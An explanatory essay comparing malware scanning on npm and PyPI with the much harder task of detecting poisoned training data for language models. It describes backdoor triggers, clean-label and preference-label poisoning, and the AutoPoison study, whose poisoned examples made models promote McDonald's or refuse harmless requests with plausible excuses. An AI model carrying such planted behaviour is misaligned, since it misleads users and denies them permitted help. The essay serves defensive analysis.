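# Why malware scanning of package registries does not carry over to scanning training data for poison

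## What are package registries and shared training datasets, and how is each attacked?

A package registry is a public store from which developers install software written by others. Two of the best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. A shared training dataset is a public collection of examples that anyone can download to train an AI model. Strangers contribute to both, and most users don't check what they download. Attackers have hidden malicious code in registries for years, and security researchers run programs that scan packages for it. Researchers have also shown that someone who tampers with a training dataset can change how a model behaves.

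### How a package reaches a user's machine

A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a description, and almost anyone can publish one. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm has more than 3.57 million packages, 7.09 billion downloads a week and minimal gatekeeping. PyPI, which is smaller, held almost 400,000 projects in August 2022, and a handful of volunteers ran it, according to *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022).

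Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches all of them. Guo and colleagues cite a figure that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages from third parties. The developer has probably never heard of most of them.

Some packages carry an install script, which is code that runs on the developer's machine during installation. Such scripts have legitimate uses, like compiling a component for a particular computer. Python packages can run code during installation through a file named setup.py. Only 2.2% of npm packages have an install script, but for years npm ran these scripts automatically, with all the privileges of the person installing. That changed in July 2026 with version 12 of the npm tool, which runs dependencies' scripts only if the developer approves them, according to *npm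 install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) from GitHub, which runs npm. The change does not affect code that runs when the developer's own program loads the package, and that code can usually read files, open network connections and look up stored passwords.

### How malicious packages get in

The easiest method is typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package under a likely misspelling of a popular package's name so that people who make the typo install it by mistake. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) lists "virtualnv", which lacks one letter of the popular Python package virtualenv. In a related attack, the attacker publishes a public package under a name that a company uses only internally, and the company's installer may fetch the public package instead of the internal one.

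Other attackers take over a package that people already use. They can steal the account of its maintainer, the person who looks after the package and publishes new versions. GitHub reported in 2026 that many recent attacks began with fraudulent messages to maintainers. The attackers then publish malware that collects login credentials from the machines it reaches, and they use those credentials to publish infected versions of more packages. Attackers can also persuade an owner to hand over a project. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) lists this kind of social engineering alongside typosquatting and account theft.

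The best-known case of a package being compromised after a handover is event-stream, an npm package with nearly two million downloads a week. Its original author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation recounts in *The event-stream vulnerability* that a newcomer with the username right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions, and Tarr transferred the package to them. Sharing publishing rights with contributors was common practice at the time. Tarr wrote in *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

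On September 9, 2018, the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that added a dependency on a small package named flatmap-stream. That package contained encrypted malicious code in a file that looked like test data. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the code tried to decrypt itself using the description of whichever project had loaded it. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, worked as the key, so the code had no effect in other projects. Inside Copay, it altered the app shipped to customers so that it checked the balance on each customer's device. If the account held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, the code sent the owner's private keys to a server. Copay confirmed that several released versions contained the malicious code. npm's security team learned of the package on November 26, eleven weeks after the release.

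The harm in this case was conditional, so a developer who tried the package on an ordinary machine would have seen nothing wrong. But the theft still required working code in the package to decrypt a file, read private keys and contact a server, and an inspector who unpacked the right file could find that code.

### How people make and reuse training data

A language model first learns from a very large body of general text. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller collection chosen for the behavior they want. Much of the openly shared material for this stage is instruction data, which consists of requests, each paired with an answer. In preference data, each entry contains a request, two answers and a label marking the better one.

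Few developers write all of this data by hand. For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took chat requests from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with answers from GPT-4.1. So members of the public wrote many of the requests, and a model wrote many of the answers. In preference data, some of the ratings come from people and others from models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five open preference datasets that many open models rely on, and scored every pair of answers with a separate model trained to judge quality. In four of the five datasets, the answer labeled as better got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The judging model makes mistakes too, so the remaining 20 to 30% is not an error rate for the labels, but it shows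 that the labels in ordinary preference data are far from uniform.

Developers also build on each other's datasets, much as programmers build on each other's packages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an Amazon team's whole recipe for fine-tuning a large model. The team used 9.01 million instruction examples, all from 17 public datasets whose records it used as distributed. Several of those datasets are compilations. One, ToolMind, draws on five earlier datasets, and another derives from conversations collected from a website where people posted their chats. Smaller projects do the same. *Instella* (2025) describes training on 2.3 million instruction pairs from other groups' datasets and then on a preference mix from the OLMo 2 project. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two instruction mixtures with 67 and 79 sources, including open datasets.

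Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to map this network. They started from 83 influential datasets and had AI agents read the documentation to find out what each one was made from, then repeated the search on the sources they found. This uncovered 430 datasets and 971 links of inheritance, most of which nobody had systematically recorded. Unwanted material spreads through these links. For example, a dataset named Caco-1.3M contained about 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. The questions came from upstream sources, and the dataset's makers had not included the test themselves. This was an accident, but deliberately planted examples could presumably spread the same way.

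Dataset builders do run checks, but the ones Chang and colleagues ran were not designed to find tampering. The team repaired malformed records, validated the format of conversations, and removed 4,187 examples in a search for test questions that would have inflated the model's scores.

### How training turns examples into behavior

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a request from the dataset and predicts the example answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the example. In many setups, including the one described in *How to train your model organism* (2026), the adjustments are based only on predictions of the answer's tokens, and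 the request serves as context. After many adjustments, the model answers in the manner of the examples, even for requests that aren't in the data.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimization, the most common of the simple methods, adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Alternatively, developers first train a reward model, which learns from the labels to score answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score well. This second method can hide where the labels came from. Chang and colleagues used no preference labels directly in their final training stage. They used an open reward model built by another group, and so inherited whatever it had learned from that group's preference data.

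Unlike a package, an example in a dataset is never executed. During training it changes the model's weights slightly, its effect mixes with those of all the other examples, and the result becomes visible only in the finished model's behavior.

### Poison and its main kinds

Poison consists of training examples or labels that someone has added, altered or selected so that a model trained on them behaves as that person wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a corrupted model. Only data poisoning can affect someone who downloads a dataset and trains on it with their own software.

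Many attacks plant a behavior that the poisoned model shows only in response to a backdoor trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or style. In an early demonstration with image classifiers, the attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, and the trained model then misread signs that had the sticker. In text, the trigger can be a single odd token, but *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists whole sentences and writing styles. An ordinary test would not reveal the planted behavior, just as it would not have revealed the malicious code in event-stream.

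Clean-label poison consists of examples whose answers or labels a careful reviewer would accept as correct. The term comes from image research. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes pictures that an attacker has altered so slightly that they still seem correctly labeled. A clean-label attack may or may not use a trigger.

An attacker can poison preference data with biased labels, changing only which of two answers is marked as better. The requests and both answers can be genuine. *GREAT* (2025) defines preference poisoning as the manipulation of reward signals through corrupted annotations.

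Researchers usually measure all of these attacks by the attack success rate, which is how often the poisoned model shows the planted behavior when someone tests for it. They also check that the model otherwise performs normally, because a visible decline would arouse suspicion.

### Measuring a detector

Measuring a detector's quality takes more than one number. The true-positive rate is the share of bad items it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad, and it depends heavily on how rare bad items are.

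In 2022, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases a week, according to Vu and colleagues, and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages a week. If those 20 were all the malware there was, a scanner with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 18 of them, along with about 200 of the 19,980 harmless releases. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be roughly 8% (18 of 218). With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be about 2 false alarms, and precision would rise to 90%.

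Precision would be lower on a large dataset. If 1,000 of 9 million examples were poison, the first of these scanners would find 900 of them but also flag about 90,000 harmless examples, for a precision of 1%. Low precision alone does not rule out a data scanner, though, because false alarms probably do less harm here. A registry that blocked 200 honest releases every week would infuriate its users, whereas a developer can often delete 1% of a training set and hardly notice.

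### What it would take for the analogy to hold

There is a good case for treating the two problems alike, because registries and shared datasets are both open supply chains, in which people reuse strangers' uploads and pass them on inside their own work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official classification of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, lists the poisoning of generative models' training data under supply chain attacks. Dataset makers are, if anything, more exposed. Conventional security keeps outsiders away with firewalls and passwords, while people who build datasets "often invite the outside world in", as Goldblum and colleagues put it. Someone who already scans every package before installing it could reasonably want to scan training data before using it.

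Registry scanners miss some malware, so a dataset scanner would not have to be perfect for the analogy to hold. It would have to give someone who has only the dataset, and does not know what the attacker wants, a list that contains most of the poison and not too much else. This requires poisoned examples to differ from honest ones in a way that a program can detect and that the attacker cannot easily remove without spoiling the attack. Malicious code tends to meet this condition, since a program that steals keys must at some point read the keys and send them somewhere. Whether poison meets it may well depend on the kind of poison. A strange token repeated in hundreds of examples is easier to find than a preference label that an honest rater could have chosen.

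## How do registry scanners recognize malicious code, and how well do they do it?

A registry scanner has to decide whether a package contains malware, often within minutes of its upload. It can compare the package with known malware, examine what unfamiliar code can do, or run the code and record what happens. Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools, which together use all three methods, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign versions of npm packages. Most of the malware dated from 2021 to 2025.

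### Comparing packages with known malware

The simplest signature is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a scanner can compare each new file's hash with those of known malware. A match is practically always right. But any edit to a file changes its hash, so, as Vu and colleagues point out, the method misses new malware even when it is very similar to old malware.

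A pattern signature can still match malware after small changes because it describes only a fragment of text that malware often contains, such as a command that downloads a file. In the test by Guo and colleagues, OSSGadget, a set of tools from Microsoft, applied 133 pattern rules and caught 92% of the malware, but it also flagged most of the benign packages. Many of the false alarms came from mentions of the download programs "curl" and "wget" in comments and README files, which never execute.

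Scanners can check names as well as contents. According to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, the registry can detect typosquats and block their publication.

### Examining the code without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it. An npm package declares its install scripts in its package.json file, so they are easy to find and a scanner can start there. Telling malicious scripts from legitimate ones is harder. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, has a rule for suspicious install scripts and ignores those on a list of known legitimate ones.

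Another tool, EMPHunter, needs no examples of malware. It groups the install scripts of newly uploaded packages by similarity and ranks the ones that stand out. In each trial, Guo and colleagues mixed 111 benign packages with one malicious package that had an install script. EMPHunter ranked the malicious package first in 49% of trials and among the top ten in 80%.

Taint analysis follows data through a program. Its rules name the sources of sensitive data, such as a function that reads stored passwords, and the sinks, such as a function that sends a web request. The scanner marks any value that comes from a source and keeps the mark on it as the program copies it, converts it or passes it to another function. If a marked value reaches a sink, the scanner raises an alarm.

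Many legitimate programs read the computer's name and many send messages to a server, so neither action alone is strong evidence of malicious code. A package that reads the name and then sends it to a server gives much better evidence. Averaged over the tools in the npm comparison, the detection rate was 40% for collecting data, 72% for sending it out and 85% when a package did both.

### Running the package in a sandbox

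In dynamic analysis, the scanner installs and runs the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do no damage. Monitoring software records which files the package opens, which other programs it starts and which servers it contacts, and the scanner checks this record for suspicious behavior. This can expose malware even if an attacker has scrambled the code so that nobody can read it, because the code still has to open the password file to steal the passwords.

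A sandbox records only what happens during the run. The malicious code in event-stream decrypted itself only inside the Copay wallet, so an ordinary sandbox would have recorded nothing harmful. Other malware resists analysis by not running if its code has been altered. Guo and colleagues found only 42 packages with defenses of this kind, and the tools caught 53% of them on average.

Sandboxes are also slower and harder to maintain. The tool Packj took about 18 seconds per package in sandbox mode, while GuardDog took less than 3. PyPI administrators told Vu and colleagues that they had enough computing power for dynamic analysis but could not realistically keep a sandbox secure.

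### Classifiers and language models

Developers can train a classifier on packages already labeled malicious or benign instead of writing rules for each kind of attack. They first turn each package into a list of numbers, called features. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector for PyPI. Its features include the number of times a package uses each of 215 security-relevant functions, whether its setup.py file contains an install hook, and how random its text strings look, since encoded text looks more random than ordinary words. Other features count suspicious sequences, such as reading a file and then using the network. The detector gives every package a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more malware.

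Classifiers can become less accurate as malware changes. A decision tree in the npm comparison caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler over that time. The average malicious package contained about 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. With so little code to measure, the features of malicious packages looked much like those of benign ones.

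Language models can read code and judge its purpose, with very uneven results. Guo and colleagues tested two tools that both used GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which had the model assess the code in three rounds and told it to challenge its earlier judgments, caught 44% of the malware. IntelGuard first retrieved similar cases from a collection that its developers had distilled from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks, then had the model compare the code with those cases. It caught 94% of the malware, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

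Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how each tool supplied the model with evidence. Access to past cases probably explains much of it, but the tools also differed in other ways. SocketAI examined at most 20 files per package, and the researchers had to rebuild it from a published description because its code was not public. They acknowledge that the commercial version may do better.

### Capability and intent

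Guo and colleagues trace most of the differences between tools to the gap between capability (what code can do) and intent (the purpose it serves). Malicious and benign packages use the same functions. The function child_process.exec, for example, runs a command on the user's computer. A build tool may call it to compile a component, and an attacker may call it to take control of the machine. A scanner can detect the call but has to infer its purpose from other evidence.

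The tools differ in how much evidence they require before flagging a package. Packj's static mode flags any package that uses one of 56 listed functions. It caught nearly all the malware but also flagged more than 6,200 of the 7,288 benign packages. At the other extreme, GENIE's rule for detecting theft of system information requires at least three kinds of information to flow into the same web request. Almost all of GENIE's alarms were correct, but it missed more than half of the malware.

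GuardDog falls between the two because it counts a single flow of sensitive data to the network as partial evidence of intent. The table shows results for six of the tools, including both modes of Packj. Recall is the true-positive rate. The false-positive rates are calculated from the numbers Guo and colleagues published.

| Tool | What triggers an alarm | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
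|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any use of a listed function | 50.41% | 98.69% | 86% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50.41% | 91.56% | 79% |
| Packj, sandbox mode | Function use and behavior during a run | 56.82% | 95.47% | 64% |
| GuardDog | Data flow, install scripts and suspicious links | 96.99% | 89.92% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison with past attacks | 98.24% | 93.82% | 1.5% |
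| SocketAI | A language model's own judgment | 98.21% | 44.41% | 0.7% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow rules | 99.76% | 46.14% | 0.1% |

IntelGuard had the highest F1 score, 95.98%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. GuardDog came second among the individual tools, with 93.32%. That is impressive for a program that uses no machine learning, but the malware was fairly easy to detect. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, made over 90% of its detections.

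The researchers found no attempt at evasion, such as scrambled code, in 80.3% of the malicious packages. They attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication, which let simple attacks keep working. That explanation fits the years they studied, but npm announced such scans in July 2026, so attackers now have more reason to hide malicious code. However, packages that combined four or more evasion techniques set off more of the tools than packages that combined two or three, because heavy scrambling itself looks suspicious.

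A second tool helps only if it finds malware that the first one misses without adding many false alarms. Adding Packj's static mode to GuardDog flagged 665 more malicious packages but also 6,015 more benign ones, which cut precision from 97% to 50%. The best pair, IntelGuard and a classifier, raised the F1 score to 97.02%.

### From the benchmark to a live registry

GuardDog's precision was 97% on the npm benchmark, where nearly half of the packages were malicious. It would be far lower in a real registry, where the malicious share is tiny. In 2022, PyPI had about 20 malicious packages among 20,000 releases a week. If GuardDog's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same as in the benchmark, it would catch 18 of the 20 but also flag about 2.5% of the other 19,980 releases, which is about 490 false alarms. Its precision would be 18 out of 508, or about 3.5%. Checking the alarms at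 one minute each would take more than eight hours a week.

Even with better tools, most flagged packages would be false alarms. IntelGuard would catch 19 malicious packages and raise about 300 false alarms, a precision of 6%. If the registry acted only on packages that both GuardDog and IntelGuard flagged, it would catch 17 and have about 80 false alarms.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the benign packages in the benchmark were the most downloaded ones on npm. Popular packages tend to contain more code, which gives rules more chances to flag something harmless. When Vu and colleagues scanned only the setup.py files of PyPI packages with PyPI's own rules, 33% of popular packages triggered an alert, compared with 15% of randomly chosen ones. If GuardDog's false-positive rate on typical npm releases were also half its rate on popular packages, its precision would be about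 7%.

A scanner that does well on one registry's malware may not do well on another's. Montaruli and colleagues tested GuardDog on a benchmark of Python packages and found that it caught only 6.6% of the malware when they limited its false positive rate to 1%.

### PyPI's abandoned pilot

In February 2020, PyPI introduced a scanning pilot whose only active check applied four pattern rules to setup.py files. Administrators disabled it two years later. In interviews with Vu and colleagues in July and August 2022, two people from the PyPI maintainer community said the pilot had produced so many false alarms that it was practically worthless to them.

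According to the interviews, an administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and each report took about a minute. The 20 malicious packages that PyPI removed every week already used up this time, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or two false alarms a week, was too high. Vu and colleagues concluded that a usable scanner could have a rate of at most 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks.

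The maintainers cared much less about missed malware. Many malicious packages had almost no real downloads, and the maintainers wanted a scanner mainly to clear away frequent, low-effort attacks. They assumed a sophisticated attacker could always get past an automated check, and in theory no program can correctly classify every possible program.

Vu and colleagues then tested PyPI's rules and two other tools on 168 malicious packages and more than 2,400 benign ones. None came close to what the maintainers wanted. PyPI's rules flagged 59% of the malware when applied only to setup.py files. When applied to all Python files, they flagged 86% of the malware but also 94% of the popular benign packages. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem, because the malware often triggered only a few.

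### A detector tuned for few false alarms

Montaruli and colleagues designed their 2025 detector with those interviews in mind. In a benchmark, an early version caught 95% of malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate fell to about 68% on 122,398 real releases collected from PyPI over 80 days. They retrained the detector with some of this newer data and then ran it on another 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 turned out to be malicious.

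| Limit on false positives | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector caught 92 malicious releases, or 43%, and raised 81 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms were real. This is far better than the old pilot. The true catch rate may be somewhat lower, because the researchers counted only malware that public databases listed or that their own detectors found, and would have treated any malware that both missed as benign.

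Checking all the detector's alarms, real and false, would take about 33 minutes a week at a minute each. Montaruli and colleagues count only the false alarms, which would take about 15 minutes, when they argue that the result fits the time a maintainer has. The false-positive rate is still about a hundred times the ceiling that Vu and colleagues proposed. So the detector would suit a registry with some paid staff better than the volunteers of 2022. It could also suit a company that only needs to check the packages it uses. With the limit at 10%, Montaruli and colleagues scanned 1,596 releases that one large company depended on and got 46 false alarms in 37 days.

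### What npm and PyPI scan in 2026

In April 2026, GitHub reported that npm received more than 30,000 packages a day, that hundreds of them contained malicious code, and that it scanned every version. A person confirmed each detection before npm acted, because a false-positive rate of even 1% would have disrupted hundreds of legitimate publishers a day.

Malware is therefore much more common on npm than it was on PyPI in 2022, which makes scanning more worthwhile. If 300 of 30,000 packages were malicious, a scanner with GuardDog's benchmark rates would catch 270 and raise about 730 false alarms. Its precision would be 27%, about eight times that in the PyPI example.

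At that point npm was still removing malware after publication. In July, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them. Depending on the result, npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The delay is typically about five minutes. npm's own description of its methods, last edited in 2024, mentions searching for known malicious content and test-running packages to look for new kinds of malicious behavior. GitHub has not said whether the new system works the same way.

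npm has also not published a catch rate or a false-positive rate, as a malware researcher complains in OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*. The researcher suspects that npm now blocks packages automatically, since people could hardly review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes each. Automatic blocking is plausible for the clearest cases, but npm can hold doubtful packages for longer. The researcher also expects the scan to catch crude attacks but miss packages that start clean and add malicious code in a later update. Scanning the update could still find that code if it is recognizable.

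Along with the new scan, npm introduced a policy that addresses the gap between what code can do and what its author intends. Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a network's defenses, closely resemble malware. npm now requires their publishers to declare such content and include a file explaining its legitimate use. A declaration does not guarantee publication. An attacker could lie in the declaration or omit it, so the policy probably mainly spares honest publishers from false alarms.

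Judging by its public statements, PyPI leaves malware scanning to outside researchers. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI has also added checks on uploads, but they test whether files follow the packaging standards, not whether they contain malware.

### The conditions that scanning depends on

The most basic reason scanners achieve these results is that malicious packages tend to contain the harmful action itself, however the attacker writes the code. Guo and colleagues found that tools detecting what code does stayed effective over the years, while tools measuring its appearance often became less effective. Packj's static mode, despite its false alarms, caught more than 97% of the malware from every period. Some recent malware is a single command that fetches the rest of the attack from a server, but the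 package still contains that command.

Scanners also benefit from having few places to look. Of the malicious npm packages, 72% used install scripts, and 21% had no malicious JavaScript code outside package.json. This advantage is shrinking. Among the 92 malicious PyPI releases that Montaruli and colleagues caught, only 38% had their malicious code in setup.py, whereas an earlier study put the share at 69%. npm's new restriction on install scripts may push more attackers toward code that runs later.

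Malicious behavior is visible when a package runs, which helps scanners detect it. The operating system can record opening a file, starting a program and contacting a server as separate events. A package that waits for a particular victim can evade detection in a sandbox, but when it does act, it does so on a specific machine at a specific time.

Attackers also reuse code. Guo and colleagues extracted 17,285 pieces of malicious code from the packages they studied, but only 5,699 were distinct, mainly because attackers publish the same code under many names. The 92 releases in the PyPI study came from 22 campaigns. *Amazon Inspector Security Research* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had identified 188,538 malicious npm packages by May 2026. AWS has linked more than 150,000 malicious packages to one campaign. Once someone has recognized the first copy, a scanner can find many of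 the others with a simple signature.

Finally, experts can usually agree on whether a suspicious package is malicious. For the npm benchmark, three specialists reviewed 7,787 supposedly malicious packages and reached a consensus on 97.4% of them. Average pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They rejected 1,367 packages that earlier collections had listed as malware. GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged the suspicious code for them, which made the task easier and may have favored those two tools in the comparison. The review took 287 hours, or about two minutes of expert time per package. Because experts can check packages this quickly and reliably, a registry can use an imperfect scanner and have a person dismiss false alarms before they harm honest publishers.

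## What can a malware scanner find in a dataset, and what does it miss?

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, scans uploads for malware, as the package registry npm does. Each dataset is a repository of files, which can include files that run code on the user's computer as well as training examples. The methods used to scan packages also work well on the files that run code.

### Code inside a dataset

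The clearest example used to be the loading script, a Python file that prepared the data for use. An early version of Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* explains that such a script could download files from any website. Hugging Face's software ran the script automatically when someone loaded the dataset, so the script was about as dangerous as an install script.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner for loading scripts and model files. It searches for risky functions, such as those that start programs or open network connections, then applies taint analysis. In more than three months at Ant Group, a financial technology company, it monitored 176,000 datasets and found 9 malicious loading scripts, or about one per 20,000 datasets. It also found 91 malicious models among 705,000. Some of the malware could steal passwords from browsers or give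 an attacker remote control of the machine.

Hugging Face has since closed this route. It stopped running the scripts by default "for security reasons", so users had to approve them. It also disabled its website's preview of datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Version 4.0.0 of its datasets library removed support for the scripts entirely, so trying to load a dataset that still depends on one produces an error, as a user found in the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*.

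Pickle files, which store Python objects such as a trained model or a table, remain a risk. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include importing a function and calling it. An attacker can use this to run any code on the computer of someone who loads the file.

According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, the datasets library automatically unpacks ZIP, TAR and GZIP archives. In an attack called archive slip, a specially made archive writes files outside the folder where it is supposed to unpack. Protect AI, a security company that scans files on Hugging Face, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that it added a check for this attack. Some datasets contain links to images or other files elsewhere on the web, and the content behind a link can change after a scan.

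The examples themselves usually come in simpler formats, such as JSON, CSV or Parquet. Zhao and colleagues rate JSON as secure because it supports only basic data types and cannot represent code. An instruction dataset in JSON may contain nothing that could run.

### What Hugging Face's scans cover

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. ClamAV compares files with the signatures of known malware. If it finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. This is milder than npm's policy of blocking some packages before publication.

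A second scan lists the functions each pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones, without running the file. Hugging Face warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof". A scanner from the security company JFrog also analyzes any code it finds in model files for signs of malicious use. Hugging Face notes in *Third-party scanner* that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so this scanner has to infer intent, as package scanners do.

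Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal's announcement (2025) mentions data poisoning as a risk of AI, but the analysis it describes is for code and unsafe file formats.

None of these scans determines whether the text of an example is safe to train on. A JSON file full of poisoned answers could pass all of them even if every scanner worked correctly.

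### A text scan that works

One of Hugging Face's scanners, TruffleHog, does search the text of datasets for secrets, such as passwords and the access keys that programs use to log in to online services. Its developer, Truffle Security, ran it on Hugging Face's public datasets, a total of 187 million files in about 815,000 repositories. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

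The scan could confirm that the credentials worked because a program can test a suspected key with the service that issued it. If the service accepts the key, the finding is correct regardless of the surrounding text. Copies of a key are also easy to trace. Someone pasted one key into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in WildChat, a collection of chats that also supplied requests for Olmo 3, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets.

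The amount of text therefore does not prevent scanning. But a scanner for poison would lack the final test, because no outside service can confirm that a sentence is poison. Secret scanning can still help prevent poisoning. Ayrey found 237 working Hugging Face keys that allowed changes to files, and an attacker with such a key could tamper with its owner's datasets.

### An install script and a poisoned example

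Suppose an npm package is described as a date formatter, but its install script reads the passwords saved in a developer's browser and sends them to a server.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which studies a poisoning method named AutoPoison, gives a poisoned example for comparison. The request is for three fun dinner party ideas, and the answer is a McDonald's-themed party where guests dress up as the chain's characters and have a meal and a game night. The researchers wanted to see whether answers like this could make a model promote the brand.

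The table shows what a scanner would find if it applied the usual checks to both.

| Check | Install script | Dinner-party example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known cases | A match if someone has already reported the same file | A match only if someone has already identified the same text as poison |
| Text patterns | Commands that read passwords and send a web request | The name of a restaurant chain, which also occurs in honest answers |
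| Taint analysis | Passwords flow into a web request | No program to analyze |
| Sandbox | A record of an opened password file and a contacted server | Nothing runs |
| Stated purpose | A date formatter has no reason to read passwords | The answer does what the request asks |

The last check resembles one that Guo and colleagues describe in the npm scanner IntelGuard, which uses a language model to check whether the code's behavior matches the package's stated purpose. The install script clearly fails this test, but the dinner-party answer passes.

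A check for bad writing would not help much either. GPT-4 rated the quality of answers that promoted the brand at an average of 7.95 out of 10, compared with 8.07 for clean answers, and scores within each group varied far more than the difference between these averages. Shu and colleagues also made poisoned answers that refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. Those averaged 4.36, so a quality check would have a better chance of finding them.

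### Testing the conditions for scanning

Malware contains the code that does the harm, whereas the dinner-party example is text that performs no action and would be harmless in a magazine. It can do harm only if a developer trains a model on it, and the developer's own software carries out the training.

The example does not contact a server either. In a variant of the attack, Shu and colleagues trained a model to include a particular web link in its answers. A scanner could compare such a link with a list of dangerous sites, but this one led to a YouTube video, so it would probably have passed. Even if the link were harmful, no computer would contact the site during training. That would happen later, when someone using the finished model followed the link.

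A scanner also has fewer obvious places to look in a dataset than in an npm package, where it can start with the install scripts. Shu and colleagues trained on 52,000 examples, and a brand name could appear in any sentence of any answer, so no part of an answer is inherently more suspicious than the rest.

One signature can catch many copies of the same malware, but this advantage only partly carries over to poisoned data. Poisoned answers can all be worded differently, and a signature of the dinner-party answer would match only copies of that answer. In this attack, though, the brand name repeats. Even the lowest level of poisoning tested, 1% of the dataset, included 520 poisoned examples. A program that counted names might detect that a fast-food chain appeared unusually often in answers about unrelated subjects.

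That would be a clue, though a weaker one than a malware signature. The program would need to compare its count with how often the name appears in clean data, and a dataset about restaurants could contain it thousands of times. The count would also include every legitimate mention. In other attacks, the poisoned examples may share no word that a program could count.

The remaining condition is that experts can confirm an alarm. The experts who checked the npm benchmark could judge the intent of specific operations on sensitive resources such as processes, memory and data.

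An expert reviewing the dinner-party example would have no such operation to examine. The brand name might look odd, but an honest writer could easily suggest the same party, perhaps for a family with children. The same text would then not be poison, because whether text is poison depends on why someone added, altered or selected it. Three reviewers might well agree that the answer is promotional, but they could not tell from it alone whether anyone had planted it.

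### Training as a sandbox

The nearest equivalent to running a package in a sandbox is training a model on the dataset and testing how it behaves. Shu and colleagues did this with OPT, a family of open language models, in three sizes from 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. They replaced between 1% and 10% of the original answers with poisoned ones, then gave each trained model 15,011 requests from a different dataset and counted how many answers mentioned the brand.

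The models had learned a general habit of naming the brand. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. The models named the brand more often as the share of poisoned examples increased, and larger models were more susceptible. So the effect of any one example depends on the rest of the dataset and on the model trained on it.

The starting model also affected how well the poisoning worked. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama-7B and its successor, Llama-2-7B, the newer model was more resistant to datasets containing up to 5% poison. Model size did not always have the same effect. With the poison that taught models to refuse requests, the middle-sized OPT model learned the behavior fastest.

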